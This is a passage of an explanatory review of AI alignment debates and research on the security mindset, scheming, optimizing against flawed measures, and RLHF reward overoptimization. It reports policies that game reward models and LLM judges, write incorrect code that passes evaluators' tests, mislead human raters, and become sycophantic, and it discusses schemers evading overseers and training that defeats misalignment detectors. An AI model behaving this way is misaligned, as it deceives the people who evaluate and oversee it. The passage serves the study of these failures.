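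This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a proposal merely because a bad input exists. But the AI would still have to recognize dangerous inputs in time. Pope offers early evidence of the right preference from conversations in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disapproved of jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). A model can disapprove of a trick and still fall for it, though, and Pope acknowledges that ChatGPT's defences quickly failed against clever users.

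Those users are real adversaries who adapt when a company blocks a trick, so the reasoning about the 99 per cent method doesn't apply to them. Pope treats them as a separate problem because the hostile search comes from outside the model. In 2023, ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards breaking its own rules. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also distinguishes the two problems. AI systems can misbehave badly when nobody is attacking them, and attackers can construct inputs that produce the results they want.

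Pope adds that the security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children, the one case in which people already shape the values of a general intelligence. A reader replied that parents childproof their homes. But childproofing limits the harm from a child's mistakes and does little to shape the child's values, so the reply doesn't really answer Pope.

### When a proposal counts as broken

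In computer security, people earn a reputation by breaking systems, and everyone can usually see whether an attack worked. Pope argues that alignment researchers rarely get such a clear result. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learned to recognize human happiness and were rewarded for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky's objection refutes it, because the objection assumes that a system trained by reward will try to maximize whatever its reward function measures.

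His other example was "optimization demons", which the researcher John Wentworth had described as self-reinforcing patterns that exploit flaws in a search and take it over. DaemonicSigil, the commenter who invented liemonds, later built a case in which gradient descent produced one, but it had only 16 adjustable parameters and looked nothing like ordinary training. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini tried a version with 1,000 parameters and got very different results, which weakly suggested that larger networks are less prone to the problem. Researchers still disagreed about what either result meant for real networks.

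The objection weakens the worst-case standard as a way of predicting failure, since a counterexample is only as reliable as the beliefs about AI behind it. But it gives developers no more reason to trust a proposal, because researchers who can't tell when a method has failed will also have trouble confirming that it works.

### Several reasons to assume the worst

Even if Pope is right that training involves no adversary, people may have other reasons to plan for bad cases. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, which appeared in 2021, Shlegeris lists several that he thinks researchers confuse. Each calls for a different answer when somebody says that a scenario is far-fetched:

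| Reason to assume the worst | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something is optimizing against the designers | The action is unusual, but a powerful search is selecting for actions like it |
| Most of the available options are bad | It is not far-fetched, and we should argue about how common the bad options are |
| A general solution should need few assumptions | It may be, but a solution to this case will also work in easier ones |
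| Effort should go where it makes the most difference | It may be, but this is where extra work helps most |
| Many unlikely things could each cause a failure | It probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing along with the rest |

He also includes a point from Ryan Greenblatt, that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans in general.

Pope's objection is a reply to the first of these reasons, but it doesn't apply to a researcher like Christiano, who assumes the worst mainly to avoid relying on unknown facts. Shlegeris's readers disagreed about whether that strategy works. One thought worst cases are often far easier to reason about than realistic ones. Another expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and was more optimistic that findings from present systems would carry over to advanced ones.

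The argument for working where effort helps most can favour either good or bad scenarios. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is researchers' progress minus the difficulty of the problem. At a chance p, the slope of the curve is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when the chance of success is 1 or 99 per cent, so a little extra progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in the middle. An optimist should therefore study scenarios that are worse than expected, and a pessimist should study ones that are better than expected, even if they think those scenarios are unlikely.

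As an example of an unlikely failure, Shlegeris imagines a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons the data. He guesses that about 100 scenarios are as plausible as this one. If they were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would again be 63 per cent.

### Being optimized against, or sampling from a bad space

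Shlegeris had mixed up the first two reasons in the table. Suppose a misaligned AI has 100 ways to get past its overseers and they block 99 of them. It will use the remaining one if it can find it, so the overseers have gained very little. Now suppose training could produce 100 kinds of dangerous model, all equally likely, and developers rule out 99 of them. They have cut the danger by 99 per cent, because training does not seek out the kind they missed.

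For training, then, the question is how likely the dangerous models are. One argument for pessimism is based on counting possibilities. Shlegeris cites the claim by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that more paths lead to an AI that only pretends to be aligned than to one that really is. Carlsmith has made a similar argument about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas a well-behaved model needs a fairly specific one, so there seem to be more possible schemers.

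Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of ways to answer every possible problem while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways get nearly every other problem wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would be useless on new problems, but such networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen.

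The bad networks exist, and some are close to the good ones. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained a neural network classifier that was right on 98.5 per cent of new examples. Near it, they found networks that did almost perfectly on the training examples but were right on less than 53 per cent of new ones, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training did not find these networks. The researchers found them by changing the training score to reward failure on the new examples, which shows how much the result of training depends on what the score rewards.

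This defeats the step from "there are more bad models" to "training will probably produce one", but it doesn't show that schemers are rare. A network that has only memorized its examples does badly on new ones, so developers notice and choose methods that avoid the problem. A schemer, however, would do well on the new examples too. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) note that several rival theories of what advanced AI will want share the justification that an AI with those motives would behave in ways that training rewards. Two models with different motives could therefore do equally well in training and, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, lead to radically different outcomes after release.

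### How developers can turn a sample into a search

Developers may optimize against a safety test without meaning to. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) imagines developers who have many ideas for training an AI, only 10 per cent of which produce an aligned one. The developers also have a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail.

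In one strategy, developers save the test until training is over, discard any model that fails, and try another idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, and the developers will need five or six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

In the other strategy, they penalize the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change can turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned one that passes. Training will probably make that change, so the chance that the finished model is aligned stays near 10 per cent. He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds" and pays the first who can. Bob puts up a poster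 announcing the test and the prize, and the first person to see it gets the answer from ChatGPT.

The same test is useful in one strategy and nearly worthless in the other, even though neither involves a malicious AI. This qualifies Pope's claim that a method keeps its success rate. Gradient descent won't undermine a method by itself, but if developers add a safety test to the score, it will search for models that pass the test.

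Even saving the test for the end may not help much. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. A commenter also doubted that the training ideas would succeed or fail independently, since many would work if alignment is easy and almost none would if it is hard. MacDermott agreed that testing matters most when some ideas work and others don't.

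### The pressure that comes from learning

Some defenders of the security mindset accept that training has no intentions but still think of it as adversarial. Yudkowsky's claim that selection matters more than intent had left many people unconvinced, so *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024) tries to say more exactly where the pressure comes from:

1. Developers will rely on security assumptions about a superintelligent AI, such as what its training data contains and what it can learn from that data.
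2. They want the AI to be better at learning than people are.
3. If an assumption is false, a very good learner may discover this, or discover something that follows from it.
4. In that case, the developers would be safer with a worse learner.
5. They are therefore in the same position as someone facing an adversary, for whom the other side's ability is a threat.

The essay's first example is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who bred groups of flour beetles and repeatedly selected the groups with the fewest adults. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, groups selected for small size averaged 20 beetles after nine rounds, compared with 178 in groups selected for large size. As one might expect, beetles in some of the small groups laid fewer eggs or took longer to mature, but in others they ate more of one another's young. This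 happened without an adversary, because selecting for small groups favored all of these ways of keeping them small.

The second example is a tabletop role-playing game. The person running it has written new rules and hopes for epic battles in which dozens of characters die tragically. The players aren't trying to spoil the game, but they learn the rules better than the person who wrote them. They discover that the alchemy rules let them make an enormous bomb from bread, garlic and a basic healing potion, and they blow up every enemy, including the final one.

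An AI might similarly learn things its developers want to keep from it. *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, an earlier version of the argument, describes developers who delete everything about a dangerous subject from the training data, leaving a gap that is itself a clue. *Truth and Advantage* compares hiding the subject to keeping an AI from noticing that the Earth is round. The AI might work that out later from trigonometry or telescopes, and developers could prevent this only by making it too limited to invent such tools.

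A commenter objected that a false assumption can be dangerous whether or not the system discovers it. A nuclear reactor or an aircraft's control system can fail because its designers were wrong, even though it understands nothing. An intelligent system might also see that an assumption will fail and do nothing about it. The essay's author answered that the assumptions in question are about the learner itself. For example, developers might assume that a model trained only to predict the next piece of text will not learn to make long-term plans.

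This reply explains why better learning can make an assumption false, but not why a system would use what it learned to cause harm. The game's players used the bomb because they wanted to win, and the beetles that ate young were in groups that Wade selected. In both cases, something rewarded the unwanted behaviour. The fourth step doesn't establish an adversary by itself either. A driver with bad brakes would be safer in a slower car, even though nothing is trying to make the car crash. The argument is convincing where training rewards behaviour that a false assumption fails to rule out.

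In one such example from the essay, developers reward an AI for writing good programs and penalize any security holes they find. Eventually the AI writes a program with a hole they can't see, and they give it full marks. If this happens often enough, the AI could learn to write holes that people can't detect. But training would favour such programs over sound ones only if the hidden hole raised the score, perhaps because the program with the hole ran faster.

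### From the first design to a released system

How far security thinking applies depends on the stage of the work. While developers are still choosing the training data and the score, nothing is optimizing against them, but a mistake will affect everything that follows. A reader of Pope's essay agreed that training is not trying to trick anyone, but argued that developers still need the security mindset to choose data and a score that will not create an adversary, because most choices would create one. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but he thought researchers had already made enormous progress in getting models to learn what developers intend. The learning-pressure argument is most useful while developers are making these choices, because they can ask, for each assumption, what would happen if the AI learned that it was false.

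Pope's and Shlegeris's arguments are strongest for training. Developers can make progress there by making bad models less likely, even if they can't rule them out. They need the stricter attitude only towards flaws that the training score rewards, including gaps in any safety test they have made part of that score.

An adversary may appear after training, since users can attack any released model and a misaligned AI may work against its overseers. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) compares such an AI to a badly built bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them, and waits for a chance to collapse. It warns that partial insight into the AI may only move the problem, as when prison guards start watching one office block and the prisoners dig their tunnel in another.

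In reply to that essay, Rohin Shah argued that developers should avoid creating a powerful adversary in the first place and try to secure one only as a last resort. Arbital recommends the same aim, but suggests that designing a very capable AI that isn't an adversary strains designers in much the same way as defending against one. Shah conceded part of this. If developers rely on a detector to catch a misaligned AI before it becomes powerful, nothing is trying to fool the detector at first. But a single random miss could create an adversary, and that failure would be hard to correct. He concluded that developers need very low failure rates even when they face no adversary, though his comment assumed that AI would improve gradually.

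By Shah's reasoning, developers have a reason to be strict during training without treating gradient descent as an enemy. They would need only a low probability of failure, which is a weaker requirement than the worst-case standard. A developer who trains one model and could reverse a failure might reasonably accept Pope's 99 per cent, but it would be unreasonable for an industry that trains hundreds of models, any one of which could do irreversible harm.

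## Mathematical results on selecting by a flawed measure

A search for high scores can go wrong without any hostile intent, and how far wrong can be calculated with simple mathematics. Suppose a system scores 1,000 plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. Each score is the plan's true value plus an error. True values and errors are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an error is as likely to make a plan look too bad as too good.

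Because the two variances add, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. True value and error are equally spread out, so on average each accounts for half of any score, which makes the winner's true value about 2.3.

This shortfall is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, when all the options are worth the same, the one that looks best falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and about 2 with 30. The shortfall is smaller when the options really differ in value. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures, it is 0.54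 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart.

The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards the average, with less reliable scores shrunk more. In the example with 1,000 plans, this means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the same plan in first place. Shrinking changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2.4, so it beats a plan that scores 4 with an error variance of 1, whose expected value is 2.

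Careful estimation doesn't remove the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that large false benefits can appear even when four common reassurances all hold: an accurate model, randomly assigned treatments in the data, the right family of models, and separate data for evaluation.

With normally distributed errors, selection still helps despite the curse. The winning plan is worth 2.3, less than the 3.24 of the best of the 1,000 plans but far more than the 0 of an average plan, and searching more plans improves the result.

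### Heavy-tailed errors

If errors follow a bell curve, extreme ones are very rare. A true value of 2.3 with an error of 2.3 is about 200 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 4.6, so a high score usually reflects some real merit. This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, looks much like a bell curve near the middle, but about one draw in a thousand exceeds 10, compared with about one in 10^23 for a standard normal distribution.

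Keeping the true values normal and changing only the errors gives these averages for the winning plan:

| Plans searched | Normal error: score | Normal error: true value | Heavy-tailed error: score | Heavy-tailed error: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 140 | 0.03 |

With heavy tails, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, and the plan with that error has a nearly average true value. A wider search therefore raises the winner's score while its true value falls back towards zero. The t-distribution's larger variance explains only part of the difference from the normal case. With a normal error of the same variance, the winner of 1,000 plans would have a true value of about 1.6.

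### Distance from the starting model

The penalty in RLHF for moving too far from the starting model is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the starting model's probability of output x, and P(x) is the trained policy's, the divergence is the sum over all outputs of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions agree. In the earlier sycophancy example, where the share of answers endorsing a mistake rose from 50 to 95 per cent, the divergence was about 0.5 nats.

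The same measure applies to best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If there are no ties, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation ranks the starting model's outputs by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, whereas the best of n has density nu^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The divergence is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 12.8 for n = 1,000,000, so even a very large n moves the policy only modestly from the starting model.

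A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that average score within that limit. If the error causes the heavy tail and true value is light-tailed, such a policy's true value is no higher than the starting model's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

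The t-distribution shows how this is possible. A score above 10,000 occurs about once in 900 billion draws. Suppose a new policy produces such scores once in a thousand answers and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 15, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.02 nats, far less than that of best-of-1,000.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit. They found the independence assumption hard to weaken. In one of their counterexamples, the errors average zero at every level of true value, but only answers worth between −1 and 1 have any error, so a very high score almost always belongs to one of those mediocre answers.

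Scores sampled from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. A separate search looked for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring input it found in 1 per cent of answers would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the starting model and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging for those two reward models, although the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible inputs. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist close to the starting model, and ordinary training may never find them.

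### Measures that leave something out

A measure's errors can be systematic. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an objective that omits something people care about. In the paper's example, an online service's true utility is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and community well-being. Limited resources keep the sum of the four squares at or below 100. The objective counts only revenue and engagement.

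Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of variety and well-being, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But the optimizer continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

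Their theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. More of each attribute must be better, and the attributes must compete for limited resources. Any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way, and the optimizer must pursue the same incomplete objective to the end. The loss is then unlimited whichever attributes the designers included.

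Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let people change the objective or switch the system off. If people assume nothing about how the system raises its score, they can't rule out that it will destroy a huge amount of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, so the best worst-case choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. If they can assume that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, they can guarantee an improvement by regularly updating the objective to cover whatever they currently care about most. A worst-case rule that rejects those assumptions would therefore reject a procedure that provably helps when they hold.

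Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimize by any method. They define a proxy as hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean.

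That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both measures, whereas always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the policies include all random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rates all policies the same. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, an unhackable proxy outside these two cases exists.

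By this definition, nearly every learned reward model is hackable. But the definition also counts policies that are better than the reward model rates them and that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem rules out one kind of proof of safety, but it doesn't show that a given system is dangerous.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a stronger claim about agents that know their environment and maximize a fixed measure of outcomes. They argue that a bad objective is dangerous because the agent pursuing it is competent. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two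 robots.

To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. When p is small, a designer has to identify many good outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable.

How daunting this is depends on the assumed numbers. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the corresponding figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the objective needs about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for a coding agent at an energy company by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that designers need millions or billions of such outcomes.

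They also assume that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others or, in a second version, nothing about outcomes outside its group. People's preferences are more regular than that. The theorem shows how a perfect maximizer could defeat a fixed objective, but it doesn't establish how much information it takes to specify real human preferences.

### Guarantees from a limited search

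Designers can also limit the search instead of perfecting the measure. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, one of the repairs that Turner and Baker considered. It picks a plan at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a starting distribution, which should consist of reasonably safe plans, such as those a person might propose. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the starting distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of picking from the starting distribution, whatever the errors in the score.

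For example, suppose that one starting plan in a million would be catastrophic, and that the score wrongly rates all the catastrophic plans as the best. A maximizer would certainly pick one. A quantilizer that chooses from the top thousandth would pick one at most once in a thousand times. In the example with normal errors, the quantilizer's choice would be worth about 2.4 on average, roughly the same as the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans. Best-of-1,000 has a similar guarantee, since each draw adds at most a one-in-a-million chance of picking a catastrophic plan.

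This worst-case guarantee holds only relative to the starting distribution. If one starting plan in a thousand were catastrophic, the same quantilizer might choose only catastrophic plans. The guarantee also weakens with repeated selection. A system that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps could make some sequences 10^10 times as likely as under the starting distribution.

A KL penalty sets no such limit. The policy with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats made scores above 10,000 about 900 million times as likely. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends penalizing chi-squared divergence instead, which is the average of P(x)/Q(x) − 1 under the new policy. It is about 500 for best-of-1,000 and about 900,000 for the policy with the rare enormous scores, so it ranks the two in the opposite order from KL divergence.

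Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r in the situations the starting policy encounters. Average speed, for instance, is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow under ordinary driving, but in their simulation an optimizer raised it by blocking a motorway's entrance ramps. If χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the starting policy, measured over the states and actions they reach, the true gain is at least (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)], with both gains in standard deviations. This bound holds only if the new policy does only things the starting policy sometimes does.

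In the example with normal errors, r is 0.71. For the best of four plans, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.3, and the actual gain averages 0.7. For the best of 1,000, the formula guarantees nothing, although the actual gain averages 2.3. The lack of a guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a policy is bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under further assumptions, that the policy that scores highest on a repaired proxy does at least as well as the starting policy.

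Marklund and colleagues also have a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if the designer can convey only a little information, there is some objective and some limited strength of optimization that together beat doing nothing. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies do better than others in the true environment. It doesn't specify how strong the optimization should be.

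### Errors that do little harm, or help

Most of these theorems concern which policies exist or which one scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead follows a simplified policy as training changes it. The policy faces a single prompt and learns from exact gradients. In the simplest case, where the model's outputs share no features, training pushes an output up or down in proportion to its current probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward.

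An error on a very unlikely output therefore has little effect at first. Shang and colleagues prove that if the true and proxy rewards differ only on sufficiently unlikely outputs, training on either one for a given length of time produces nearly the same policy. This gives some mathematical support to Foster's view that training does not teach a system to exploit flaws it never encounters. But for the result to hold, the initial probability of these outputs must shrink exponentially with the length of training, so a rare loophole may still matter in a long training run. A proxy that gives too low a reward to an already below-average output also usually does no harm.

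Some errors in the reward even help training. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1 per cent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10 per cent, and all the others have a reward of −1. At first, training pushes up the mediocre answer about 90 times as hard as the best one, and the policy can keep favouring the mediocre answer for a long time. Wrongly giving that answer a reward of −1 lets training move to the best answer without this delay.

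Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when training a small language model to follow two instructions. When one instruction was much easier, rewarding partial success could teach the model only that one, whereas rewarding only complete success could teach it both. They also tried rating reward models without counting errors that their theory classed as harmless. The new ratings usually predicted training results better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. The theory can explain why some errors matter less than others, but developers can't yet use it to certify a reward model.

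### The assumptions in dispute

Critics of the maximizer picture can accept most of the pessimistic theorems but deny that they apply to real systems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result of unlimited loss requires an optimizer that pursues one objective to the end, and Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that finds the best policy for its objective. A system that makes a limited search from a safe starting point, under an objective that people keep correcting, meets neither condition. Defenders then have to address whether developers will keep the search limited, since Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining a system also limits the value it can produce.

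The result on heavy tails is harder to dismiss this way, because the bad policies are close to the starting model and need not maximize anything. It depends on how errors behave at scores too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. Designers have some control over this. If they cap the score at 10, a policy that reaches the cap once in a thousand answers gains about 0.01 instead of 15. Kwa and colleagues note that a cap can also create errors, as when a trading system ignores the size of a very large loss. A capped score also can't distinguish a worthless answer that reaches the cap from a good one.

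Designers have less control over whether errors are independent of true value. Training can favour features, such as a confident tone, that raise the score but make the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence best explains why earlier experiments found overoptimization even though the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

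## Experiments that train a policy against a reward model

Researchers can measure how readily a policy learns to exploit a reward model during ordinary training by comparing the reward model's scores with a better judge's ratings as training goes on. In an early experiment with language models, the better judge was a group of people.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts. A moderate amount of this training worked well. Raters preferred a fairly small policy's summaries to those written by the posters 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

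The team then trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with their preferences. One Reddit user's own summary of his post said that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. An overoptimized policy's summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". A complaint about a broken fridge became "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". All eight of the overoptimized summaries in the paper contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and some form of the invented word "thoghtwise", though each still conveys the rough gist of the post.

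The reward model also had a milder fault, a bias toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 per cent of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time. The trained policies did write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the largest policy's lead over imitation, and the rest seems to have come from better quality.

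### A model in place of the raters

Human ratings cost too much for anyone to trace this rise and fall in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

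In this design, the gold score is correct by definition, and the researchers can look it up for any output. Any gap between the two scores is therefore the proxy's error, not the result of tired or inconsistent raters.

For each method, the gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score was d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning. In both formulas, α reflects how much the early optimization helps, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to accurately predict results up to n = 60,000.

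The formulas also give the distance d at which the gold score peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, if α were 0.6 and β were 0.1, best-of-n would peak at a KL divergence of 9 nats, which means choosing from about 22,000 answers, and the gain would be 0.9 standard deviations of the gold score. Halving β would move the peak to 36 nats and double the gain.

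Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could optimize against them for longer and gain more. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence worked no better than stopping training early.

Independent errors that follow a bell curve would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it, so they cannot explain why the score peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are nearly always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps making answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

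The experiment leaves out two problems. Real raters make mistakes, but the gold model's score is treated as correct by definition, so a policy that learned to get high gold scores for bad answers would look like a success. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### How far the data can carry a policy

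Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the paper's results.

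The reason is a version of the selection problem with 1,000 plans. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so they can at most identify the best of those 2M. If the answers' true values follow a bell curve, the value of the best one rises very slowly as the number of answers grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4.

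Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less wastes information, and allowing more risks optimizing the reward model's errors. This is a first step towards measuring how much optimization a reward model can withstand. So far the result holds for answers whose true score another model can supply.

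### When people are the judges

Wen and colleagues tested the fallibility of the people whose approval developers want, which the gold model leaves out. After the policy was trained, their evaluators approved more wrong answers and made more mistakes overall. On the story questions, where evaluators chose between two answers, their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent in one version of the experiment, worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

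In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The policy learned to write incorrect programs that also passed the three to five unseen tests that evaluators later devised. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. In one case, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set, while the untrained model's more readable attempt had passed 58 per cent.

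When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the effect, and that reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce it.

The later criticism that the reward model never saw the stories and the policy saw little of them is most damaging to the story results. Chandna and colleagues noticed the problem because the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 per cent of the time. The programming task had a similar fault because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result.

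Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They said that many companies also shorten their training inputs, and that the experiment withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long text. The second point is only partly convincing, because their own evaluators had three minutes with the text and the reward model had no access to it. The programming result is better evidence because its reward, though deliberately weak, resembled the way real evaluators checked programs.

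### Language models as graders

Many developers now use a language model to grade another model's answers, and policies have found some very simple ways to get high grades from such judges. In an experiment described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge with 72 billion parameters compared each answer with a correct solution, which should have made it hard to fool. The policy ended up producing only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," and the judge consistently accepted them.

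*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what the policy takes advantage of. The most common involve surface features that tend to accompany good answers, such as length, politeness, tidy formatting and agreement with the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a case of excessive agreement outside the laboratory, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that it encouraged a user who claimed to be God. Other policies invent plausible reasoning for an answer they reached in some other way, or address the judge directly.

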